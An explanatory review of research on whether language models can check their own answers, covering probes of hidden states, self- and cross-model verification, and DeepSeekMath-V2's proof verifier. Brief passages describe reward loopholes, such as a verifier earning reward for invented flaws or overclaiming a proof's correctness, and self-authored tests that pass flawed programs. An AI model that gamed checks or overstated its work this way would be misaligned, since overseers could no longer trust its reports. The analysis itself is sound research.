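If most rechecks only confirm an answer, stopping sooner should save computation with little loss of accuracy. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers and stopped Qwen3-8B at the first one. This saved 29.9% of its tokens, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means about a quarter more wrong answers. When a second small model judged from the problem alone whether to let the chain run to a third candidate, accuracy was 81.8% and the token saving was 24.5%.

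Blocking only selected rechecks did less harm to accuracy. Long and colleagues collected 10,000 earlier rechecks, which GPT-5 labelled by whether they had found an error. When the model began a new recheck, a program found the 30 most similar ones and blocked the new one if more than 80% of those had been unnecessary. Chains became 8% to 9% shorter. Average accuracy rose by about half a point for Qwen3-8B and QwQ-32B, which could be chance, and fell by 0.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. However, the decision about when to check relied on GPT-5's labels rather than the model's own judgement. Other methods use the model's hidden states instead of its text to decide when to stop.

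## Signals of correctness in the model's hidden states

A language model computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, at each of its layers for every token it processes. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, this list has 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the answer the model has just written is correct. Training the probe doesn't change the model. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

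If a probe accurately predicts whether the model's answers to new problems are correct, the hidden states contain information that correlates with correctness. The model may not use this information when it writes its next words. The information may also reflect something other than correctness, such as how easy the problem is.

### Probing each answer in the chain

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, probed QwQ-32B and five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. They split each chain of thought wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" began a new line of reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash picked out the answer in each piece, if there was one, and compared it with the known answer. The probe used the last layer's hidden state at the end of the piece to predict whether that answer was correct.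 They trained a separate probe for each model on each of four datasets: GSM8K, MATH (the source of MATH-500), AIME problems, and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. Many of the best probes were linear.

The main measure was AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic. Probes on larger models generally did better.

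On MATH, the probe's verdicts were 80% accurate for this model and 89% accurate for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The other published scores imply that the probe accepted nearly 40% of the smaller model's incorrect answers and somewhat over 20% of the larger model's. For the larger model, 94% of accepted answers were correct, compared with about 79% of all answers. That improvement is useful, but it falls well short of making review of the accepted answers unnecessary.

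Zhang and colleagues also emphasise that the probes are well calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 80% of the answers with a score near 0.8 are correct. The average gap between the scores and the actual share of correct answers was mostly 0.1 or less, but was 0.13 or 0.14 in three of the 24 cases. Calibration alone is a weak test, because if 83% of answers are correct, a probe that gives every answer a score of 0.83 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. QwQ-32B's probe had a gap of only 0.03 on GSM8K, yet judging by its other results, it classified about 95% of the wrong answers as correct.

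Probes also had some success at predicting whether an answer would be correct before the model had finished writing it. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning, 69% halfway, 74% just before the end, and 79% at its peak. Roughly 70% of the answers in this test were correct, so calling every answer correct would have been about as accurate as the probe was halfway through.

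The same method worked much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no reasoning training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long chains of reasoning strengthens the signal. But Llama gave only one answer per problem, so its probe probably had about a sixth as many training examples.

### From one dataset to another

A general signal of correctness should let a probe trained on one kind of problem work on another. The table gives the AUROC for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

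| Probe trained on | Tested on GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes trained on GSM8K or MATH worked well on the other dataset, but the GSM8K probe was little better than guessing on logic questions. Calibration worsened more than ranking. The average gap between the MATH probe's confidence and the actual accuracy rose from 0.03 on MATH to 0.28 on AIME, so a score that justifies accepting an answer on one dataset may not justify it on another. Ranking also varied by model. The MATH probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a ranking score of 0.97 on AIME, though that test had only 25 problems, while the one for QwQ-32B scored only 0.55 on the easier GSM8K.

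### Stopping when the score is high

Zhang and colleagues then used the MATH probe to end each of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's chains at the first answer that scored above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the model wrote 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%, a difference of about two problems. With a threshold of 0.9, it wrote 19% fewer tokens and accuracy stayed at 88.6%. Stopping every chain after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a threshold of 0.8, which used a similar number of tokens.

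They conclude that the model has information about correctness and fails to use it, which would fit with how rarely its many rechecks change an answer. It may fail to use this information because these distilled models learned by imitating R1's chains, with all their rechecking, and a reward for correct answers alone does not favor stopping early.

### How a small model matches a result to a target

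Researchers have traced the information from the hidden state to the verdict in at least one simple case. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a recipe based on R1-Zero's to train Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target that changes each time. After training, the model always tried combinations one by one and labelled each either "this works" or "not" followed by the target. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, it made four failed attempts before writing 40 × 14 / 20 = 28.

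The model reaches its verdict on that last attempt roughly as follows:

1. It writes the result, 28, and an opening bracket. The next word will be "this" or "not".
2. Attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, link the result to the 28 in the prompt. When a result is correct, 33 of the model's 576 heads place at least 10% of their attention on the target. They respond to earlier occurrences of the same token, so they can register that the two numbers match. Nearly all of them are in the first 22 of the model's 36 layers.
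3. The output of these heads moves the hidden state into a region that activates particular units in the second half of the network.
4. Those units raise the probability of words such as "success", "yes" and "correct", and the model writes "this works".

After an incorrect result, the late layers instead favour words such as "not", many of them in Chinese.

Lee and colleagues tested this account on 300 problems that the model had solved and labelled correctly. Each time the model was about to give a verdict, they switched off some of its attention heads. Without the 33 heads, the model rejected nearly all of its correct solutions and kept searching, though it occasionally rejected a correct solution and then recognised it. Switching off just three heads, all in layer 17, had almost the same effect. Switching off the later units made "this" less likely, but it usually remained the most likely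 next word, so those units are only part of the mechanism.

Because every test problem had a correct solution, the experiment shows that these heads are needed to accept an answer. The model seems to reject answers by default when it detects no match.

The researchers could also make the model accept a wrong answer by adding the direction that their probe had found for "solved" to its hidden states. When the target was 46, for example, the model wrote "52! Yes, we got it!" They give only a few such examples, but in these the information in the hidden state clearly affects what the model writes.

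The mechanism was less compact in other models. In the version of Qwen2.5-3B without Countdown training, switching off the 33 heads still disrupted verification, but switching off the three heads had a weaker effect. Reinforcement learning may have concentrated a mechanism that already existed. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the researchers had to switch off 351 heads, and the model still usually recovered, evidently because it had another way to check. It first rejected the solution, then wrote something like "Wait, 68 − 11 + 5 is 62 so that works."

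This mechanism depends on the prompt stating the number that a correct result must equal. Prompts for most proofs and open questions contain nothing comparable. A prompt may state the conclusion to be proved, but reaching that conclusion doesn't show that the earlier steps are valid. Ordinary MATH problems don't state their answers either, so the probes that Zhang and colleagues trained must have detected something else.

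### Correct answers or easy problems

A probe that predicts correctness may be detecting how difficult the problem is. Suppose a model faces equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and gets 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. A random correct answer then comes from an easy problem 90% of the time, and a random incorrect answer comes from a hard one 90% of the time. A probe that detects only whether a problem is easy would rank 81% of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer correctly and tie on another 18%, which count half, for an AUROC of 0.90. It would reach this score without being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same problem.

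Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, puts this in a formula:

AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems)

Here λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both answers are to the same problem. If each problem has only one answer, λ is zero and the AUROC compares only answers to different problems. The MATH test that Zhang and colleagues used has about seven answers for each of 491 problems, so λ is probably below 1%, and their AUROC of 0.84 comes almost entirely from comparing answers to different problems.

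Difficulty alone can produce scores this high. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek's R1 was correct from whether R1's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded, and reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using the solution itself. Hidden states also contain information about difficulty. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), linear probes explained 22% to 37% of the variation in difficulty of programming problems for reasoning models, after adjusting for solution length.

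Bulut directly tested whether a probe on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's hidden states could predict which solutions were correct, using 256 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems. After only four tokens, the probe had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems. But on 22 problems with a good mix of right and wrong attempts, its average AUROC within a problem was 0.496, no better than guessing. This average stayed near 0.5 at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens. A probe designed to ignore differences between problems did slightly better, reaching at most 0.556. The signal was much stronger on a few problems, in two cases because the failed attempts were short and skipped most of the reasoning.

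This is strong evidence against claims that the first few tokens reveal whether an attempt will succeed. It is weaker evidence against the findings of Zhang and colleagues, whose probes mostly used hidden states from the point where the model states an answer, after it has done the reasoning. Bulut makes the same point, and predicts that Zhang's results would shrink substantially with a control for difficulty.

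The early-stopping result gives some reason to think they wouldn't disappear entirely. A probe that detects only difficulty gives every answer in a chain a similar score, so it can help decide which chains to shorten but not which answer to stop at. Kang and colleagues lost 2.9 points of accuracy when they set the length of each chain from the problem alone, while Zhang and colleagues lost 0.4 points and saved about the same share of tokens. This comparison is only suggestive because the models and benchmarks differed, and Kang and colleagues included harder problems.

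Hidden states can also help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, but only on some tasks. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions of correctness across questions once those predictions accounted for difficulty. On a logic task, they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. A classifier that used only the visible text did about as well, so the hidden states may not have held any extra information about correctness.

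Question difficulty probably accounts for most of what probes detect in the first few hundred tokens, and for an unknown share of what they detect once the model has produced an answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) proposes a sensible minimum standard, that a probe should count as evidence of internal knowledge only to the extent that it outperforms a classifier given features of the question, such as its length, subject and keywords. According to the paper, most probing studies omit this control.

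### When the model has the information but doesn't act on it

Researchers can hold difficulty fixed by planting an error. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, made paired versions of 500 arithmetic problems with two to four linked steps. The earlier answer in the conversation was right in one version and wrong in the other. Linear probes distinguished the two with an AUROC above 0.98 for all four models tested, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters. The probes also worked on kinds of error missing from their training data, with an AUROC above 0.91.

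With ordinary prompting, none of the models expressed any doubt in 258 responses each. When Qwen3-4B reasoned at length first, it expressed doubt in only 1% to 2% of responses. When asked for a confidence score, the models mostly gave extreme values that did not separate right answers from wrong ones. The relevant information seems to be present in the models but missing from their responses, which developers might address by rewarding accurate statements of confidence.

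The evidence is narrow, though. The errors were planted, and an out-of-place number in the conversation may be easier to detect than a mistake the model made itself, as GPT-4's results on Game of 24 suggested. The probes also failed to predict which planted errors would make the final answer wrong, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53. But Goel and colleagues had trained them only to detect the errors. And even without planted errors, the models got just 23% to 31% of the problems right under ordinary prompting, so there were few right answers for the errors to change.

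Even a reliable internal signal of failure may not help a model find the right answer. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters on a version of Countdown in which it could abandon an attempt and return to an earlier step. Probes predicted whether a solution would succeed, with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the solution. The researchers then looked for directions in the hidden states that would make the model solve more problems, deriving them from the probes, from the average difference between right and wrong solutions, and from direct optimisation for correct answers. None consistently improved the model's reasoning.

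This fits what Lee and colleagues found. Moving the hidden state towards "solved" changed the model's verdict on 52, but it didn't produce a combination that made 46.

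## What a second pass by the same model adds

Most users can't read a model's hidden states, but they can show the model its finished answer and ask whether it is correct. If the model approves correct answers more often than incorrect ones, keeping only the approved answers will raise accuracy among those kept. The size of the gain depends on both the model that wrote the answers and the model that judges them.

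### How base models filter their own answers

Song and colleagues measured the gain for base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question in the GSM8K test set and judged each answer once. The researchers then compared the accuracy of the answers that passed with that of all the answers.

They asked the model for a judgement in several ways. It could reply only "Correct" or "Incorrect", with the probability of "Correct" as the score. It could write a short justification and then give a verdict or a mark out of 10. Or it could compare answers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. The table covers Qwen-1.5 models that wrote a justification and gave a mark, with 8 as the pass mark.

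| Parameters | Accuracy of all answers | Gain from filtering | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 points | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 points | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 points | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 points | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 points | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 points | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 points | 15.0% |

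The gain stays at about two points from 4 billion parameters upwards. But the largest model makes half as many mistakes as the 4-billion-parameter one, so a similar gain removes a larger share of its mistakes. The last column is the relative gap, which Song and colleagues calculate for each question and then average. It grows with model size, apart from a dip at 7 billion parameters. They conjecture that it rises linearly with the logarithm of pre-training compute.

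The trend appears only with some ways of asking a model to check its answers. In tournaments, the 72-billion-parameter model achieved 32% of the possible improvement, but the 32-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than with no filter. The trend also disappeared in the chat versions of Qwen-1.5 and the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5. Reasoning models go through even more training after pre-training, so there is little reason to expect the trend to hold for them.

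All the models rated their own answers generously, most often giving 10 out of 10. Their ratings were also consistent. When Qwen-1.5-72B judged the same answer 64 times, it usually gave nearly the same verdict. Repeating the question would therefore add little for short answers like these, though repeated passes over a long proof may work differently. Changing the question helped more. Qwen-2-72B gained 2.1 to 2.5 points from any one of three methods, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three.

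Very small models may make their answers worse when they revise them. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters often changed correct answers to wrong ones, while models with 12 billion or more made better use of their own feedback. The paper acknowledges that models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters have improved themselves in other research, so the threshold probably depends on the task and the model family.

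Song and colleagues also had models judge each other's answers. Larger verifiers produced larger gains, but larger generators produced smaller ones, which the researchers attribute to larger generators making mistakes that are harder to detect. In self-verification, the same model is both generator and verifier, so these two effects work in opposite directions as the model gets larger.

### Thirty-seven models checking one another

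Lu and colleagues extended this comparison to reasoning models. They tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Sixteen were base models, and the other 21 had received further training and came from the Llama3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. The DeepSeek models were four Qwen models trained on R1's output, not R1 itself. The nine sets of tasks covered mathematics, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, common sense and specialist knowledge.

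Each verifier saw a problem and an answer, reasoned in writing, and called the answer correct or incorrect. The prompt described the answer as a student's, so a model checking its own work was not explicitly told that the work was its own. Lu and colleagues averaged the verifier gain over three situations: a model checking itself, checking others in its family, and checking other families.

Self-checking produced the smallest gains, and checking answers from other model families produced the largest. For Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the gain from self-checking was minimal. Models that were better at solving problems gained no more from self-checking than weaker models did. They were more likely than weaker models to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. GPT-4 had made the opposite mistake with graph colourings,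 rejecting nearly all the correct ones.

Mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles benefited more from checking than questions about facts did. But self-checking added little on any of the nine tasks.

Lu and colleagues compared the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 base models with versions trained for reasoning. The trained models rejected fewer of their own correct answers but accepted more of their own wrong ones, and the gain from self-checking fell. The gain from checking other model families' answers rose, especially for Qwen3.

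The generators behind these averages differ in strength. Qwen3 and DeepSeek were among the best solvers, so the other families they checked were mostly weaker models, which leave more room for improvement. The verifier in the earlier example, which accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, added 35 points for a generator that is right 40% of the time, but it would add under 8 points for one that is right 90% of the time.

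Headroom doesn't explain why false acceptances rose, but a change in the models' mistakes might. Reasoning training changes both how a model checks answers and which mistakes it makes. When a model checks answers from other model families, those answers stay almost the same and only the checking changes. The gain rose in that case, so training probably made the models better at checking in general. Self-checking could still become less useful if the remaining mistakes were harder to catch.

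The study also limited every output to 8,192 tokens and discarded any without a final answer. That limit is tight for reasoning models, since DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged about 10,300 tokens per problem in Kang and colleagues' experiments. It would tend to remove the problems that needed the most thought, which may be where a second pass matters most.

### Why strong models' mistakes are harder to catch

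Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how much the generator's strength affects verification. They had 14 open models and GPT-4o judge one another's answers to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. A strong model's mistakes might be harder to catch only because it makes them on harder problems. To rule this out, the researchers used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, and compared one wrong answer from each.

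On the same set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The pattern was similar for nearly every verifier and in all three subjects.

Case studies suggest why a stronger model's mistakes may be harder for a verifier to catch. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, and the verifier could notice the contradictions. A stronger model might overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from that mistake, so its later steps were consistent with the earlier ones.

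Two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in their thinking mode, were also worse at catching mistakes from strong generators, although the decline seems to have been milder. Unlike the other verifiers, they caught more mistakes as problems became easier.

The difficulty of a problem mainly affected how often verifiers accepted correct answers. In one problem, Alice and Bob have identical bags of five differently coloured balls. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The probability that the bags match again is 1/3. GPT-4o got 1/5 when it solved the problem itself, so it rejected a correct solution.

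If verifiers often check an answer by solving the problem again and comparing results, they will reject more correct answers on problems they can't solve. On multiple-choice questions, they can do worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer and accepts about half of the wrong ones, because the generator picked the same wrong option. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why verdicts on their hardest logic questions were worse than chance.

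A stronger verifier does not always help much more than a weaker one. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the verifier helped most when a weak or middling generator attempted problems of medium difficulty. With strong generators, or on very easy or very hard problems, the two verifiers produced similarly small gains.

### When the solver and the checker make the same mistake

Similar models may make poor checkers because they tend to repeat the same mistakes. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 40% of the time and the wrong answer 12 half the time, with its other answers scattered. It checks each answer by solving the problem again and accepts the answer if the two match. The scattered answers rarely match, so out of 100 answers it accepts, on average, about 16 that are correct and 25 that are 12. About 39% of the accepted answers are correct, compared with 40% before the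 check.

Suppose the checker is a different model that is also right 40% of the time, but answers 12 only 2% of the time. It accepts the same 16 correct answers but only one of the twelves, so about 94% of the accepted answers are correct. Although the two checkers are equally good at solving the problem, the second is far more useful because it makes different mistakes.

Lu and colleagues looked for this effect among the three smallest models from each of the four trained families, all with at most 14 billion parameters. A separate program turned each solution into a list of numbers representing its content, and the researchers measured how similar two models' lists were on average. The more similar the solver's and verifier's solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. When the solver and verifier came from different families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. Within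 families, the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

Similarity could be a proxy for strength here, because good solvers often write similar solutions and their mistakes are hard for any verifier to catch. Lu and colleagues' other measure of similarity largely removes differences between solvers. It takes the likelihood each verifier assigned to a solver's text and subtracts the average across all verifiers for that solver. Verifiers still accepted more wrong answers from solvers to whose text they assigned a higher relative likelihood, and gains across families still fell.

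Differences between verifiers could still explain the benefit, though. A strong reasoning model might assign low probability to other families' short solutions and also be good at checking them, in which case unfamiliarity wouldn't be the reason it checks them well. Both measures also compare whole solutions, which can be worded similarly but reach different answers. A more direct test would count how often two models give the same wrong answer to the same problem, and compare this with how often each accepts the other's mistakes.

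Song and colleagues found that a larger model from the same family can make the same mistakes as a smaller one, or at least miss them. They repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5-7B on answers it had generated and approved itself. Over several rounds, the model became less likely to produce at least one correct answer in a large number of attempts, because it had settled on wrong answers that it approved for some questions. The same decline occurred when Qwen-1.5-72B approved the answers, but not when the researchers filtered them with an answer key.

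### Picking one answer out of eight

Besides judging a single answer, a model can also use a second pass to compare several answers it has written and pick the one it thinks is best. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* found that models from before the reasoning era were no more reliable at choosing among their own answers than at producing one.

Jain (2026), in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, tested newer models on 86 AIME problems with eight attempts each. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer for 54.7% of the problems, but picked a correct one for only 41.9%. According to Jain, this recovered 36% of the headroom, which is the difference between the accuracy of a single attempt and the share of problems with at least one correct answer. These figures imply the accuracy of a single attempt, x:

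(41.9 − x) / (54.7 − x) = 0.36, so x ≈ 34.7

GPT-5.4-mini scored about seven points higher, or six problems, when it picked the answer it judged best than it would have with one attempt. On another 11 problems, it had written a correct answer but picked a wrong one. Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43% of the gain possible from always picking a correct answer when it had written one. Majority voting didn't solve the problem, because the answers varied too much.

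Jain also tested outside verifiers. Compared with self-selection, a stronger verifier from another family raised the score by 3.5 points, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. On 86 problems, that is three more correct answers or two fewer, and either difference could be chance. If the loss is real, a verifier should not be chosen just because it is a different model.

The paper describes the selection gap as a structural ceiling that widens as models become more capable, but its evidence comes from only two models, both the small versions in their families. The scores are also surprisingly low. R1 solved 76.7% of the 2024 AIME problems, so a 2026 model that finds the answer to only 54.7% in eight tries was probably facing unusually hard problems or doing very little reasoning. If it was doing little reasoning, the results may not apply to reasoning models at full effort. This is a single-author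 workshop paper, and the experiment would be worth repeating with larger models.

Still, the result is more favourable to self-checking than the paper's title suggests. The seven-point gain is useful, and larger than the roughly two points that Song and colleagues found in the base models above. However, there was a lot of room for improvement, and comparing eight answers may be easier than judging one alone.

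### Problems the model never solves

A second pass would be most valuable if a model could recognise good reasoning that it could never produce, because it could then guide its own training on problems it can't solve. *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source* (2026) tested this on 51 AIME problems that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, had failed in all of 1,024 attempts. The model met none of the success criteria, which the researchers had fixed before the experiment began, and they cancelled a larger experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model.

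They then claimed that the failure was general. In 17 further measurements on models with up to 72 billion parameters, they planted errors in chains of thought and found that the models' confidence in the final answer hardly changed. A reviewer pointed out that the altered chains still displayed the original answer. A model could have read it there, so the test couldn't show whether the model relied on the reasoning.

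Better tests showed that the models responded to errors in the reasoning at every size the researchers confirmed. For each problem, the model also assigned the planted error a lower probability than the text it replaced. Instruction tuning made the models' yes-or-no verdicts five times as good at separating sound chains of reasoning from altered ones.

The original test still failed, so the experiment doesn't support using a base model this small as its own teacher on such problems. It is weak evidence about reasoning models, which are larger and better trained. The corrected tests suggest that a model can detect something wrong in a solution to a problem it can't solve, much as Goel and colleagues' probes detected planted errors that the models didn't mention.

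### Checks already made, or errors the model can't see

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from a second pass because they already check their work while solving the problem. They searched the outputs of their 21 trained models for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of Llama3's and Qwen2.5's. Qwen3 and DeepSeek, which rechecked without prompting, also gained least from a second pass.

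This fits the explanation but is only weak evidence for it, because it covers just four families, which differ in many other ways. A model can also use such phrases without really checking its work. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) call this problem "superficial self-reflection" in *Trust, But Verify*.

The accuracy a model loses without rechecking is a better guide to how much checking it does while solving. When Long and colleagues blocked rechecks, average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points. A second pass added about as much for many of the base models that Song and colleagues tested. Rechecking during solving could therefore plausibly reduce the gain from a second pass by about two points, though the two studies used different models and tasks. It is unlikely to reduce the gain by much more.

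A more worrying explanation is that the model can't detect its remaining errors. A model that misreads a question while solving it may misread it the same way while checking its answer. Something similar can happen when a model writes its own tests. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026), all 35 game-playing programs scored at least 0.70 on tests written by the agents that built them, yet 15 played worse than a random player.

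Both explanations predict small gains and a high false acceptance rate. Suppose a model makes 40 mistakes on 100 problems, and its checks can catch 30 of them. If it checks only after solving, it accepts 10 of the 40 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 25%. If it checks while solving and fixes those 30 mistakes, the only wrong answers left for a second pass are the 10 it can't catch, and the model accepts all of them. Its false acceptance rate is now 100%, although it checks just as well as before and gets 90 problems right instead of 60.

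The example also shows that both explanations can be true at once. Earlier checks can remove the errors a model is able to detect and leave those it can't. Researchers still need to measure how many errors the earlier checks removed and whether a different checker could catch the rest.

Researchers could test whether checking has merely moved from the second pass into the solving stage by blocking a model's rechecks while it solves problems and then giving it a second pass. If the checking has moved, the second pass should recover most of the lost accuracy. Long and colleagues ran only the first half of this experiment, blocking the rechecks. Another way is to switch off the model's long chain of thought. Zhou and colleagues came close to this, because their Qwen3 generators answered in non-thinking mode. Verifiers still missed most of the stronger generator's mistakes in the Qwen2.5-72B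 example. Thorough rechecking beforehand therefore can't be the main reason those mistakes were hard to catch, although a model in non-thinking mode may still do some brief checking.

Researchers could test whether the remaining errors are hard to detect only for the model that produced them by giving the same wrong answers to that model and to an unrelated one that solves problems equally well. If the unrelated model catches more, the original model has a blind spot for its own errors, but if both miss them, the errors are hard to detect in general. Lu and colleagues' results on similarity suggest blind spots, but their comparison didn't match verifiers for skill. Jain's outside verifier helped, but it was stronger than the generator, so its advantage may have had nothing to do with being a different model.

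The best-supported claim is that capable models make mistakes that most checkers find hard to spot. There is reasonable evidence that these mistakes are even harder to spot when the checker is similar to the model that made them, but the size of this effect is unclear. Checking during the first pass probably explains a small part of why a second pass helps reasoning models less than expected.

Some of these models' verdicts on their own work contain useful information. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), Qwen3-4B wrote eight solutions to each training question, filtered them with its own verdicts, and trained on the ones that passed. Its score rose by 10 points on the 2026 AIME and by 6.7 points on HMMT, another mathematics competition. Ten points on the AIME is only three problems, and some of the improvement may have come from the extra training. But results generally improved with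 more generation and stricter filtering, which would be surprising if the verdicts were worthless.

A model may miss errors that it is capable of understanding. *Self-Trained Verification* uses a model that is given a reference solution to teach a verifier that is given only the attempt. The teacher is the same model with more information, which suggests that the model misses some errors because it doesn't know what a correct solution looks like.

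## Training a model to judge its own answers and proofs

A reward for correct answers gives a model no credit for recognising that its answer is wrong. Developers can also reward accurate judgements, but they need to know which judgements are accurate. When a problem has a known numerical answer, a program can check the judgement by comparing the model's answer with the known one. Proofs cannot be checked this way, so someone has to read the argument.

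In November 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. While developing it, Shao and colleagues had a proof generator write a proof and assess it in the same response. The generator tended to rate its proof as correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. It could improve a proof once the verifier had identified the flaws, so its main weakness was finding them.

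### A verifier trained on expert scores

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from the Art of Problem Solving website, prioritizing olympiads, team selection tests and recent problems that ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs, revising each over several rounds because its first drafts were terse and full of errors. Mathematicians then scored a random sample, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or gap.

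The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any flaws, and gives a score. It doesn't see a reference solution. Training rewards it for matching the expert:

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

The verifier earns 1 if its score for a proof exactly matches the correct score, and 0 if it calls a fatally flawed proof perfect. But it also earns the full reward if it correctly scores a bad proof 0 while describing a flaw that doesn't exist. This matters because false criticism can make later attempts worse, as probably happened when GPT-4 invented edges in its critiques of graph colourings.

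To close the loophole, experts also rated the verifier's written analyses, and DeepSeek trained a meta-verifier to predict their ratings. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. DeepSeek multiplies the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, which is between 0 and 1, so the verifier can earn no reward for a correct score if it invented the reason.

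On proofs held out of training, the meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Meta-verification therefore seems to have improved the analyses but not the scores. Even the improvement in the analyses is a little uncertain, because training had rewarded the verifier for high ratings from the same meta-verifier. Some of the rise could come from analyses that the meta-verifier rates higher but that are no more accurate.

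### Rewarding the proof and the self-assessment

DeepSeek then trained the generator to write a proof followed by an assessment in the verifier's format. The verifier's score for the proof is R_Y. The reward for the assessment, R_Z, depends on how close the generator's own score is to the verifier's, multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of the written analysis. The total is

R = 0.76·R_Y + 0.24·R_Z

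The table assumes that the written analysis gets a full rating whenever the generator's score is right.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

(The range in the third row depends on the rating of the analysis, which gets partial credit for a score that is half a point off.)

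The generator earns a reward of 0.24 for reporting a fatal flaw and a further 0.76 for fixing it. The reward therefore encourages it to report flaws it can't fix, but more strongly to fix the ones it can.

This also lets the model learn from problems it can't solve. Suppose all eight proofs in a group are fatally flawed, and the generator correctly marks two of them as flawed. With the standard GRPO formula, those two get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If only correct proofs were rewarded, all eight would get an advantage of zero.

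However, the generator does not need to be very sure of a proof for the reward to favor claiming success. Suppose it estimates that a proof has a probability q of scoring 1 and will otherwise score 0. Ignoring the rating of the analysis, the expected reward from the assessment is 0.24·q for claiming a perfect score and 0.24·(1 − q) for claiming a 0, so claiming a perfect score is better whenever q is above 50%. Making sure that 99% of accepted proofs are correct would require a much higher threshold. DeepSeek's prompt tells the model to give itself a 1 only if it can't find any issue, which may make it more cautious than the formula alone would.

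### What the experts graded

DeepSeekMath-V2 performed very well in contests, but human experts graded only some of its results.

| Test | Result | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
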